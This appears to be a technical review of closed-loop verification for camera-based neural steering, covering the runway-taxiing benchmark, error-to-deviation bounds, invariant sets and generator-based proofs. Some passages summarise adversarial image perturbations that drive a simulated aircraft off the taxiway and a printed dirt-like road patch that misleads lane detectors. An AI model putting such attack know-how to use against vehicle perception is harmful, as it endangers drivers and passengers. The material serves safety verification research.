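# Closed-loop verification of camera-based steering: from bounds on perception to bounds on lateral deviation

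## The steering loop and what has to be proved

Closed-loop verification of camera-based steering is the effort to prove mathematically that a vehicle steered by camera will stay in its lane or on its runway. The loop is closed because each steering action changes the next camera image, which the software then uses to steer again. Engineers have long known how to analyse such loops when an instrument measures position with a known accuracy. In camera-based steering, a neural network estimates position from an image, and there is no accuracy figure that holds for every image.

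Much of the research uses the same test case, an aircraft that steers itself along the centerline of a runway as it taxis. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets it up in the flight simulator X-Plane 11 with a Cessna 208B moving at 5 m/s. A camera on the right wing takes one picture per second, and the steering software receives no other input. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 10 m from the centerline.

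### Once around the loop

The aircraft's *state* consists of two numbers, its crosstrack position and its heading error. Crosstrack position, p, is the sideways distance from the centerline in metres, positive on one side and negative on the other. Heading error, θ, is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the centerline, and p increases when θ is positive. The distance travelled down the runway is not part of the state, but it changes the camera image, so it counts as part of the environment, along with the light and the weather.

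The camera produces colour images of 200 by 360 pixels. Julian and colleagues cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the rest to greyscale, cut it into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and replaced each block with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, presumably to keep the painted markings visible. They then shifted the brightness so that the mean is always 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the network less sensitive to lighting. The result is an image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. An image this small allows a small network, which is quicker to verify. Theirs had three hidden layers with a total of 32 ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

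The network turns the 128 numbers into an estimate of p and an estimate of θ. The perception error is the estimate minus the true value. A steering law then converts the estimates into a steering angle φ. In the version that ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, and most later work use, the law is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where the aircraft has to put in its estimates, since it does not know the true p and θ. The minus signs steer it back toward the center. The aircraft then moves according to

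p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

with speed v = 5 m/s and L = 5 m, the distance between the front and back wheels. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, use a time step Δt of 0.05 s for the motion but let the controller choose a new φ only once a second, so each image governs twenty steps of motion. Because v/L equals 1 per second, a small steering angle held for one second turns the aircraft by about that same angle.

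In the steering law, p is in metres and both angles are in degrees. Several papers print the law without giving these units, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists heading error in radians with the same two gains. The angles cannot be in radians, because an aircraft 3 m off the centerline and parallel to it would then get a steering command of 2.2 radians, or 127 degrees. The loop would also behave badly for small deviations. Near the centerline it acts like a spring with a damper, and engineers describe such a system by its damping ratio, which is 0 if it swings forever and 1 if it returns as fast as it can without overshooting. With φ and θ in degrees, the ratio is about 0.87. In radians, it drops to about 0.11, and when the aircraft holds each steering angle for a full second, the swings grow instead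 of dying out. The rudder law in Julian and colleagues' original system is further evidence for degrees. Its gains are different, 0.015 for position and 0.008 for a heading in degrees, but their ratio is nearly the same.

As an example, suppose an aircraft is 3 m from the centerline and pointing 2° away from it, and the network reads both numbers correctly. The steering angle is −0.74 × 3 − 0.44 × 2 = −3.10°. During the first 0.05 s, p grows by 5 × 0.05 × sin 2°, or 0.0087 m. The heading changes by 0.05 × tan(−3.10°) = −0.0027 rad, or −0.155°, so θ falls to 1.845°. The next image arrives after twenty such steps, or one second. By then the aircraft has drifted out to 3.05 m, but its heading error is −1.10°, so it now points back toward the centerline.

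Now suppose the network estimates 2 m instead of 3 m, a perception error of −1 m. The steering angle is then only −2.36°, and one second later the aircraft is 3.08 m from the center with a heading error of −0.36°. So far, the aircraft is only 3 cm farther from the center than it would be after a correct reading. But it also points 0.74° less toward the center, so the camera takes its next picture from a different position and angle.

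### What a network verifier can settle

A neural network verifier is a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs, which can contain infinitely many, whereas testing checks inputs one at a time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of the task. The tool receives a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. It can prove that the output condition always holds, produce a counterexample, or run out of time without an answer. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

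The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, computes linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose to decide the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again on each. Many of the algorithms in such tools assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. The organisers tightened their 2026 rules for counterexamples because the old numerical tolerance could let a proof and a counterexample both count as correct.

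For the taxiing network, the natural input region is a box around one image, in which each pixel value may rise or fall by at most δ. Julian and colleagues write the property as a robustness condition: if every pixel changes by less than δ, the output changes by less than ε. To find the largest output change possible for an image, they run a verifier on several values of ε in parallel and narrow the range around the value at which the property starts to hold. The result is a *per-frame certificate*, a proof that the perception output for one image stays within stated limits under every allowed change to that image. In a made-up example, the estimated crosstrack position stays between 2.6 and 3.4 m when each pixel value in the image may change by up to 0.02.

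An operator would instead like a proof that covers every image the camera might take from 3 m out, including those with wet tarmac, tyre marks or a low sun, but nobody can write that set down. A box around one photograph leaves out most of the set, and a box that lets all 128 pixels range from 0 to 1 also includes random static and every view from the other side of the runway, so the resulting limits on the output would be useless. Cai and colleagues give an equivalent example for a car. The requirement that a network report five metres for every image with a car five metres ahead is not a mathematical statement, because the images also depend on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues knew of no established method for modelling the possible images, and two years later Akinwande and colleagues still treat the camera as having no closed-form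 description.

The problem is much easier without the camera. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), tools such as Verisig, POLAR and ReachNN already certify neural network controllers that receive position and velocity directly. Most proofs about camera-based steering therefore replace the camera with a mathematical model, such as a second network that generates runway images from p and θ. Such a proof applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that the model matches the real camera.

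### From single states to sets of states

Cai and colleagues write the vehicle's next state as D(x, C(P(x, e))). The perception system P, which is the camera or its stand-in, makes an image from the current state x and the environment e. The controller C turns the image into a steering command, and the dynamics D give the next state from x and that command. The environment can change at every step. A proof has to cover every allowed starting state and every allowed sequence of environments.

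The *reachable set* at a given time is the set of all states the vehicle could be in then, from any allowed start and under any allowed image. The aircraft in the worked example starts 3 m out, pointing 2° away. If the images can make the network's position estimate wrong by up to 1 m in either direction, but its heading estimate is correct, the possible states one second later form a short, nearly straight line. The line runs from 3.02 m out with a heading error of −1.85° to 3.08 m out with a heading error of −0.36°.

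Computers can rarely calculate such sets exactly, so they use an *overapproximation*, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. The simplest one here is the rectangle with p between 3.01 and 3.08 m and θ between −1.85° and −0.36°. It includes the state 3.02 m with −0.36°, which no misreading within the allowed metre can produce. If the rectangle stays clear of the runway's edge, so does the aircraft, but if it touches the edge, we can't tell whether the aircraft can get there, because the part that touches may contain only unreachable states.

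The survey *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* defines the general problem as deciding whether a system that starts in an allowed state can ever reach an unsafe one. An ideal analyzer either proves that the system cannot or produces an example run in which it does. A tool that uses overapproximations often has to return "undecided" instead.

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the aircraft never leaves once it is inside. With perfect perception, the single state p = 0 and θ = 0 forms an invariant set, because the steering angle there is zero and the aircraft rolls straight ahead. The runway is not an invariant set. Steering changes the heading first and the position only afterwards, so an aircraft at the edge with its nose pointing outward will leave the runway regardless of the network's output.

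### Staying on the runway and returning to the center

Researchers usually try to prove two properties of the taxiing aircraft, and both have counterparts for a car in its lane. The first is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, so p stays between −10 and 10 m. The second is that the steering brings the aircraft to the center and keeps it near there. Cai and colleagues formalize the second property by requiring the reachable set to shrink over time and settle into an invariant set around the centerline.

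The first property only makes sense for a given set of starting states. A common choice lets p start anywhere between −10 and 10 m and θ anywhere between −10° and 10°, but from some of those states the aircraft crosses the 10 m line even if the network makes no error. For example, an aircraft 9.7 m out and pointing 10° outward gets a steering angle of −11.6° and crosses the line before it has finished turning. The useful result is therefore a map of the starting states from which the aircraft provably stays within the 10 m limit.

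A reachability computation covers only a fixed number of steps. The specification in Akinwande and colleagues' paper covers 320 steps of 0.05 s, which is 16 seconds or about 80 m of runway. An invariant set removes the time limit, because an aircraft inside it stays inside however long it taxis. The second property therefore matters for safety as well as comfort. If every allowed start leads into an invariant set that lies within the runway, and the aircraft stays on the runway until it gets there, then the first property holds for all time.

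Neither property concerns a single image, which is all a per-frame certificate covers. Julian and colleagues' experiments illustrate the difference. In 400 simulated runs without interference, the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centerline after 20 seconds and never much more than 1 m. They then searched for image changes that would make the controller fail. At each step, a verifier found the small change to the current image that would push the rudder furthest to one side or the other, and a search program chose the side. With pixel changes of up to 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1, the search found a sequence that took the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. At 0.04 it found one that took 11 steps. At 0.027 it found none, though this doesn't prove the aircraft is safe at that level. A per-frame certificate for 0.027 would look much like one for 0.028, and an engineer could not tell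 from either whether changes of that size can make the aircraft leave the taxiway. Julian and colleagues conclude that robustness alone cannot determine how much disturbance the aircraft can safely tolerate.

Each of the 26 disturbances was small, and each acted on an image that the earlier ones had helped to produce. A frame-by-frame guarantee covers one image at a time, usually one recorded in advance, but safety depends on a long sequence of images that the vehicle's own errors help to produce. Even if the error stays within its limit in every frame, that may not limit how far the vehicle strays. The methods in this field try to determine whether a per-frame limit can be turned into a limit on lateral deviation over a whole drive, and what else must be known about the vehicle and its camera to do so.

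## How a limit on each frame's error limits lateral deviation over time

Suppose a proof limits the perception error in every frame to at most ε_p metres in crosstrack position and ε_θ degrees in heading. During ten minutes of taxiing at one picture per second, the aircraft acts on 600 slightly wrong estimates. In a stable feedback loop, the effects of these errors don't accumulate, because later images show where earlier errors have taken the aircraft, and the steering law corrects for it. If the effects did accumulate, even a tiny error limit would be useless after a few minutes. For the taxiing aircraft, the limit on lateral deviation is almost the same number as the limit on perception error. This result requires the error limit to hold in every state the aircraft can get into, including those it reaches only because of perception errors.

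### The taxiing loop as a linear equation

For small angles, the sine and the tangent are nearly equal to the angle itself in radians. At 10° the difference is about 0.5% for the sine and 1% for the tangent. Replacing both with the angle makes the equations of motion linear:

dp/dt = 0.0873 θ

dθ/dt = φ

Here p is in metres, the angles are in degrees and time is in seconds. The number 0.0873 is the speed of 5 m/s times π/180, and φ has no factor in front because v/L is 1 per second. The steering law acts on the estimates, which are the true values plus the perception errors e_p and e_θ:

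φ = −0.74(p + e_p) − 0.44(θ + e_θ)

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the other two gives one equation for the crosstrack position:

d²p/dt² + 0.44 dp/dt + 0.0646 p = −0.0646 (e_p + 0.595 e_θ)

The left side describes the spring and damper of the previous section. Its natural frequency is √0.0646 = 0.254 rad/s, so without damping one oscillation would take about 25 seconds. Dividing 0.44 by 2 × 0.254 gives the damping ratio of 0.87 mentioned earlier. On the right side, the two errors appear only in the combination e_p + 0.595 e_θ, where 0.595 is the ratio of the two steering gains, 0.44/0.74. One degree of heading error therefore has the same effect as about 0.6 m of position error.

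In the version of the loop that updates the steering once a second, if the network overestimates the position by 1 m in a single frame, the steering angle is wrong by 0.74° for one second. This leaves the aircraft 3 cm to one side with its nose turned by 0.74°. If nothing corrected the heading, the aircraft would drift another 6.5 cm every second, almost 4 m in a minute. But the following images show the deviation, and the steering corrects it. The displacement peaks at 11 cm after four seconds, then falls to 5 cm after ten seconds and 1.5 cm after fifteen.

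Because the equation is linear, the displacement at any moment is the sum of the contributions from all past frames. If the network makes the same 1 m error in every frame, the latest frame contributes 3 cm, the one before it 8 cm, and the five before that 11, 11, 11, 10 and 9 cm. With all earlier frames included, the total is 1.00 m, whether the aircraft has processed a hundred frames or a hundred thousand.

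Errors that change over time can do slightly more harm than a constant one. The effect of a single error eventually swings past zero to the other side, so the worst sequence of errors has one sign until about 25 seconds before the moment of greatest deviation, and the opposite sign after that. For an aircraft that starts on the centerline and parallel to it, the limit in continuous time is

|p| ≤ K (ε_p + 0.595 ε_θ), with K = (1 + q)/(1 − q) and q = exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²))

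where ζ is the damping ratio. The number q is the fraction by which an aircraft released off-center overshoots the centerline on its way back. With ζ = 0.87 it is only 0.0044, so K is 1.009. With ζ = 0.1 it would be 0.73 and K would be 6.4, because badly timed errors could then push the aircraft in rhythm with its own swings.

For ε_p = 0.5 m and ε_θ = 1°, the combined error is at most 0.5 + 0.595 = 1.095 m, and the aircraft stays within 1.009 × 1.095 = 1.10 m of the centerline. If the aircraft starts off-center, its starting offset adds to this bound, but almost none of that offset remains after 20 seconds. The same formula also gives the largest combined error that keeps the deviation within a required limit, which is how the later section on perception contracts uses it.

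Updating the steering once a second hardly changes the result. K falls to about 1.00, and the limit is still 1.10 m. The linear loop remains stable as long as the aircraft holds each steering angle for less than about 4.5 seconds. A strict proof would also have to account for the small error from linearizing the sine and tangent, for instance by treating it as another bounded disturbance.

The formula also helps explain how the attack by Julian and colleagues could take the aircraft off the taxiway. In a loop with K near 1, an aircraft that starts near the centerline cannot get 10 m away from it unless the combined perception error reaches almost 10 m at some point. Their rudder law and simulated aircraft differ from the equations here, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the small pixel changes caused large perception errors, at least once the aircraft was well away from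 the centerline.

### Why a constant bias stays

If the network always estimates the position b metres too high, the aircraft settles at p = −b, where the *estimated* position is zero. The steering angle there is zero, so the aircraft keeps rolling parallel to the centerline, b metres away from it. A constant heading bias of 1° similarly shifts the position where the aircraft settles by 0.6 m.

The limit derived above is nearly the best that can be proved from the two error limits alone. With ε_p = 0.5 m and ε_θ = 1°, the formula gives a limit of 1.10 m, and constant errors can hold the aircraft 1.095 m off-center. Proving a limit below 1.095 m would require knowing more about the errors, for example that they change sign often or that their average is close to zero.

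Controllers can remove some constant offsets. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) treats road curvature as a lasting disturbance and steers a car through tight curves without a steady-state error, using only visual input. This works because the deviation caused by a curve shows up in the camera-based estimate, so the controller can correct it. With a constant camera bias, the estimated deviation is zero while the car is still off center. Only outside information, such as a map, a second sensor or knowledge of how the network tends to err, can reveal that offset.

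### The error limit has to hold wherever the aircraft can go

The derivation assumed that the error limits ε_p and ε_θ hold at all times. In practice, verification or testing establishes them only for a certain region of states, since a network that is accurate near the centerline may be inaccurate at the runway's edge or at unusual angles. The argument therefore seems circular, because the limits are known to apply only while the aircraft stays in that region, and we rely on the limits to show that it stays there.

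An invariant set resolves the circularity. Suppose the error limits of 0.5 m and 1° hold whenever p is between −2 and 2 m and θ is between −4° and 4°, and the aircraft starts at the center, parallel to the centerline. If it ever left this region, there would be a first moment when it did. Until that moment the error limits would apply, so the aircraft would stay within 1.10 m of the center, and a similar calculation shows that its heading error would stay below 3°. It therefore could not cross the region's boundary. The states that the aircraft can reach under these error limits form an invariant set inside the region where the limits are valid.

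If the limits hold only within 1 m of the centerline, the argument fails, because errors of the permitted size could take the aircraft to 1.10 m, where nobody has checked the network. The aircraft may still be safe, but the argument doesn't prove it. The limits must hold at every position and heading the aircraft can reach, and for every image its camera could capture there.

A computer can search for an invariant set directly, without a formula like the one above. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for the taxiing aircraft, with the same motion equations and steering gains. The next section describes the proof.

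### Staying close to the training data

The error limit may also grow with distance from the center. Let it be R₀ at the centerline and increase by S metres for every metre of deviation. If D is the largest deviation, the error is at most R₀ + S·D, and the loop turns this into a deviation of at most K(R₀ + S·D). Solving D ≤ K(R₀ + S·D) for D gives

D ≤ K·R₀/(1 − K·S)

provided that K·S is less than 1. With R₀ = 0.3 m and S = 0.5, the taxiing aircraft stays within 0.61 m. As S approaches 1, the limit grows without end, and for good reason. If the estimate falls short by one metre for every metre of deviation, the network outputs zero wherever the aircraft is, and the loop has lost its feedback.

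Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, proved a general version of this result for linear systems. They measure distance from the training data, the images for which the true position is known, instead of distance from a centerline. Their argument joins two statements. Near a training image, the perception error is at most the error on that image plus S times the distance from it. And if the perception error is small, a suitable controller keeps the vehicle near its planned path, which lies close to the training data. Each statement assumes what the other delivers. The main theorem gives the condition under which the two together make a sound proof:

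K ≤ (1 − d/r)/(S + R₀/r)

In this formula, d is how far the vehicle would stray from the training data with perfect perception, and r is the distance from the training data up to which the slope S is valid. K is again the worst-case factor relating perception error to the deviation it causes, now for the whole state. If the condition holds, the vehicle never gets further than r from the training data, and the perception error always stays within a known limit.

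Engineers can influence both sides of this inequality. More training images reduce d, and a better network reduces R₀ and S. The controller determines K, and Dean and colleagues add the inequality as a constraint when they compute the controller. A poor network therefore requires a less sensitive controller, which follows the planned path less closely. For a class of systems in which a constant error does as much harm as any other error of the same size, Dean and colleagues also construct an error with slope S that makes the loop unstable as soon as K reaches 1/S, so the condition is not just a result of cautious mathematics. The taxiing loop nearly belongs to this class, because its K is 1.009 and the factor for a constant error is 1.

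The weak point is the bound on how fast the perception error can change near a training point. S. Dean and colleagues estimate this bound by sampling many states around each training point, taking the steepest change in error that they find, and adding a margin that depends on how densely they sampled. The margin is valid only if the error changes smoothly, which they assume. Their theorem also assumes that the vehicle's state alone determines the image, with no changes in light or weather, although they expect many of the results to carry over to image noise that the perception system can tolerate.

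They tested the method on synthetic images of a moving white circle and on dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. The controlled object was a point that could accelerate freely in two directions, not a car that has to steer. In 200 runs for each of three perception systems, controllers designed with the extra condition kept the point near the training data. Under standard controllers, designed without it, the point drifted away until perception failed. One of the three systems matched visual features with stored images and may not satisfy the smoothness assumption, but it worked in these tests.

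*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan et al., 2026) extends the approach to nonlinear vehicles. It explicitly bounds the error of the linear approximation and lets the limit on perception error vary with the state. Because the method plans the path and the feedback together, it can choose a path along which the camera is more accurate. In a simulated car task with images from an overhead camera, 1.6% of 750 runs violated a constraint, compared with 6.5% for a controller planned as if perception were perfect. The remaining violations are compatible with the theorem, because its invariance argument assumes a valid error limit. The paper obtains this limit by fitting a curve above measured errors, but the fit allows some outliers to lie above the curve.

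### Large errors that depend on the state

A uniform limit describes many perception systems poorly. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) gives a test case in which the perceived heading of a vehicle is wrong by sin(x + y) radians, where x and y are the vehicle's coordinates. The error can reach one radian, or 57°. With 57° as the uniform limit on heading error, the taxiing formula would allow a deviation of more than 30 m. But the error depends only on position, so anyone who knows the position can calculate the error and subtract it.

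Sun and colleagues first model the perception system's errors by fitting a Gaussian process to pairs of true and perceived states. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives an expected value and its uncertainty. For each perceived state, the fitted model returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95% probability. Predictable bias moves the ellipsoid's center, which the controller acts on, and unpredictable error makes the ellipsoid larger.

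A *barrier function* then has to show that the vehicle stays safe wherever in the ellipsoid it really is. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The requirement, for every perceived state and every true state x in its ellipsoid, is

dh/dt + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the chosen steering command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Sun and colleagues use α(h) = 0.1h. Far inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. The safe set is therefore invariant.

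This makes better use of what is known about the error than the linear formula does. A large ellipsoid is acceptable near the middle of the lane, because almost any steering command satisfies the inequality there. Near the edge, the ellipsoid must be small enough that a single command satisfies the inequality for every state in it. If training fails because accuracy is too low, the algorithm collects more perception samples and tries again. If it still finds no controller after a fixed number of rounds, it returns the perceived states that caused the failure, so engineers can improve the perception system for those states.

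Sun and colleagues tested lane keeping in CARLA with a neural network that detected the lane lines. The car had to stay within 3.5 m of the center, and it started in positions from which it would have left the lane within a second with zero steering. Without the learned error model, the car left the lane in 61% of the ten-second drives. The model reduced this share, and did so with fewer samples when the algorithm chose where to collect them.

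The theorem is sound, but the trained controller does not fully meet its conditions. Training checks the inequality at 10,000 perceived states, with 32 possible true states for each, which does not guarantee that it holds at the states in between. The safe set is also too large. If it includes every heading, a car at 3.49 m that points outward will leave it whatever the controller does, for the same reason that the runway is not an invariant set. Sun and colleagues also warn that the 95% applies to each state separately, not to a whole drive. The section on statistical bounds discusses this limitation.

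Later work also builds on invariant sets. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) computes one set that bounds the error of a running state estimate and another that bounds the estimate's deviation from the plan. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrects the perceived lane position during the drive using a control invariant set, which the vehicle can always stay inside with suitable steering. Domain experts must specify which environmental factors the correction covers. Both guarantees still depend on an adequate description of the perception error.

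### Measuring lateral deviation on roads

This suggests judging a lane detector by how far the car strays when steering by the detector's output, rather than by how well the detected lines match the image. Sato and Chen (2022) do this with two measures in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*. *End-to-end lateral deviation* is the largest distance between the car and the lane center during a closed-loop drive, which lasts one second (20 frames) in their experiments. *Per-frame simulated lateral deviation* uses the detector for only one frame. The simulated car then follows the true lane center for several more frames, and the measure is its largest deviation divided by the number of frames. This measure estimates the harm done by one frame's error and takes much less computation than the end-to-end measure.

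The closed-loop test used 100 one-second clips from comma2k19, a dataset of real highway drives. A simple motion model calculated where the car would go, and a geometric transformation of the recorded images showed what the camera would see from there. Openpilot 0.6.6, an open-source driver-assistance system, did the steering. The four lane detectors each work differently. SCNN classifies each pixel as lane line or not, UltraFast picks one point per image row, PolyLaneNet fits a polynomial to each line, and LaneATT adjusts straight candidate lines.

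They ran every clip with and without an attack. The attack, taken from *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), was a printed road patch that looks like dirt and misleads the lane detector. Accuracy in the table is the conventional measure, the share of lane-line points that the detector places within 20 pixels of their annotated positions.

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Deviation, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Deviation, attack |
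|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |

PolyLaneNet is by far the least accurate detector without an attack, but it keeps the car as close to the center as the others do. Under attack, it has the second-lowest accuracy but the smallest deviation. But this ranking is not very stable. When Sato and Chen trained the detectors further on images from the same collection, PolyLaneNet's accuracy without an attack rose to 93%, and under attack SCNN deviated slightly less than PolyLaneNet (0.52 m against 0.54 m).

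They also calculated, for each detector, how strongly the measures correlate with end-to-end deviation across clips. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means none.

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Per-frame simulated deviation, no attack | Per-frame simulated deviation, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | −0.65 | −0.13 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| UltraFast | −0.58 | −0.24 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
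| PolyLaneNet | −0.60 | −0.27 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| LaneATT | −0.57 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

A useful accuracy measure should correlate negatively with deviation, because high accuracy and small deviation are both good. Sato and Chen therefore seem mistaken in reading the negative values in the first column as a sign that progress in accuracy may have made driving worse. Their own check supports this, since the distance in metres between detected and true lane lines, for which small values are good, correlates positively with deviation. In ordinary driving, then, accuracy is a moderately good guide to which clips will go badly for a given detector, but a poor guide to which detector drives best. Under attack, it is nearly useless for both purposes.

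The per-frame simulated deviation does far better under attack, with correlations of at least 0.93, but this supports per-frame guarantees less than it seems to. Sato and Chen computed the attacked values on frames from the attacked drive, after simulating all the earlier steps, so each value already reflects where the attack had steered the car and could not be computed from the original recording alone. The window is also only one second long, so a constant bias that takes several seconds to move the car to its new resting position would have little effect on the measured deviation.

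These results are for detectors published between 2018 and 2021 and do not necessarily describe cars on sale today. The general point does not depend on these figures. Sato and Chen (2021) had already found, in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, that the most robust model by conventional measures was the least robust in closed-loop driving.

### The limit of 0.735 m within 2.5 seconds

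The earlier study counted an attack as successful if it moved the car sideways by more than 0.735 m in less than 2.5 seconds, a criterion from Sato and colleagues. The 0.735 m is the gap between the side of a centered car and the lane line on a US highway. The lane is 3.6 m wide and the reference car, a Toyota RAV4, is 2.13 m wide including its mirrors, so the gap is (3.6 − 2.13)/2 = 0.735 m. On a narrow local road, the gap is only 0.285 m.

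Sato and colleagues set this time to an attentive driver's reaction time, which they took from California's handbook for commercial drivers. The handbook allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act on it, both for braking in ordinary driving. People who supervise an automated system are probably slower. In a simulator study that the paper cites, 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system failed. The dirty-patch attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of 80 highway and local-road scenarios, in about 0.9 seconds on average.

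One wrong frame achieves almost nothing. The car in these tests limits how fast the steering can turn, and Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph the most extreme command moves it at most 0.3 mm sideways before the next frame arrives. A small error that lasts is much more dangerous. If the front wheels of a car with wheelbase L point δ radians away from where they should, the car turns at a rate of vδ/L. After t seconds its heading is wrong by vδt/L, it moves sideways at v²δt/L, and it has strayed by

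y = ½ (v²/L) δ t²

At 29 m/s, or 65 mph, with a wheelbase of 2.7 m, reaching the lane line in 2.5 seconds takes

0.735 = ½ × (29²/2.7) × δ × 2.5² = 973 δ

so δ is 0.00076 radians, or about 0.04°. At the end the car's heading is wrong by only 1.2°. The same steering offset would move the taxiing aircraft 1.2 cm in that time, because the factor v²/L is 5 m/s² for the aircraft and 311 m/s² for the car.

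The calculation assumes that nothing corrects the offset. In a working loop, the camera would show the car moving away from the center, and the controller would steer back. The drift can continue only if the perception error grows with the deviation and hides it, so that the system still places the car near the middle when it is on the lane line. This is the case S = 1 from above, in which the loop has no feedback left. To rule it out, a proof has to bound the perception error at every position between the lane lines, including positions the car would reach only under attack.

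## The runway taxiing proof with generated images

Katz and colleagues train a second network to generate runway images, which turns the images a camera could take into a set that a computer can work with. The network takes four numbers (the crosstrack position, the heading error and two latent variables) and produces an image of 8 by 16 pixels, like those the steering network receives. The latent variables represent whatever makes two images from the same state look different, such as how far down the runway the aircraft is. Katz and colleagues then define the images the camera could take at a crosstrack position of p = 3 m as all the images this network produces for that position as the other inputs vary.

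If the image network passes its output straight to the steering network, the two form a single network with four inputs, and the image is only an intermediate result. A verifier can get useful bounds for a small region of those four inputs, but not for 128 free pixels. The rest of the proof uses an existing method for controllers without cameras, which Julian and Kochenderfer had applied to networks that tell pilots how to avoid a collision (Katz, 2023, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*). Much of the later work on the taxiing aircraft starts from the version that Katz and colleagues presented at a conference in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022.

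### How the generator learns to draw a runway

The image network is the generator of a *conditional generative adversarial network*, a design that Mirza and Osindero introduced in 2014. Training involves two networks with opposite aims. The generator G takes a state s and random latent values z and produces an image. The discriminator D takes an image and a state and estimates the probability that the image is a real one from that state. In the standard form, both networks work on the same quantity:

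min_G max_D  E[log D(x, s)] + E[log(1 − D(G(s, z), s))]

The first average is over real images x with known states, and the second is over generated images. The discriminator raises the sum by giving real images values near 1 and generated images values near 0. The generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. Training alternates between the two. Many practical versions change the formula but still train the generator and discriminator against each other.

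For a given state, the best possible discriminator outputs r/(r + g), where r is how often an image occurs among the real ones and g is how often it occurs among the generated ones. If an image is three times as common among the real images as among the generated ones, the discriminator outputs 0.75, and the generator can improve by producing that image more often. In the ideal case, training ends when r equals g for every image. The discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere and the generator produces each image exactly as often as the camera does, though real training only approaches this.

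The discriminator needs the state as input as well as the image. Otherwise, the generator could produce a realistic image of the runway from 5 m to the left when the state is 3 m to the right, and the proof would then pair states with the wrong images.

Katz and colleagues trained on 10,000 images from X-Plane 11, which supplies the true position and heading for each one. All the images come from the same 200 m of runway, which the aircraft crosses in 40 seconds at 5 m/s.

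### Making the generator small enough to verify

The first generator was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Such networks are good at producing images but hard to verify, so Katz and colleagues replaced it with a plain network with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each.

They tried two ways of training the plain network. The first was the same adversarial contest, and it led to *mode collapse*, where the generator produces only a few of the variations found in the real images. The contest doesn't reliably prevent this because the discriminator evaluates images one at a time, so a generator that produces a single convincing image for each state can do well for a long time. Mode collapse is dangerous in a safety proof because the proof leaves out every image that the generator cannot produce. Fewer images make the proof easier, so a badly collapsed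 generator could yield a guarantee that looks excellent but leaves out many real images.

The second way was distillation, in which the plain network learned to reproduce the convolutional generator's image for the same four inputs. The convolutional generator already produced varied images, so the plain network could copy that variety without having to learn it through adversarial training.

During training, each latent variable ranged from −1 to 1. Some of the resulting images contained artifacts, patterns that do not occur in real runway images, so Katz and colleagues restricted both variables to the range from −0.8 to 0.8 for the proof. This removes 36% of the possible pairs. The restriction is reasonable, since the steering network's reaction to an artifact could make the proof fail for a reason irrelevant to taxiing. But some of the removed pairs may have produced realistic images that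 the remaining pairs do not, so the guarantee depends on a choice about which generated images look right.

According to Cai and colleagues, the joined network has seven ReLU layers, four from the generator and three from the steering network, with 1,056 ReLUs in total. Its last layer gives the estimates of p and θ, and the steering law turns these into a steering angle. The network is small by current standards, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes it as a benchmark for verifiers, which have to prove that it stays close to a simple linear approximation.

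### One step for one cell

The state space for the proof runs from −11 to 11 m in crosstrack position and from −30° to 30° in heading error. Katz and colleagues divide each range into 128 equal parts, which gives 16,384 rectangular cells of about 0.17 m by 0.47°. For each cell, they must find the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can produce for any state in the cell and any allowed latent values. They don't divide the latent range, so the steering bounds for each cell must cover all the image variation.

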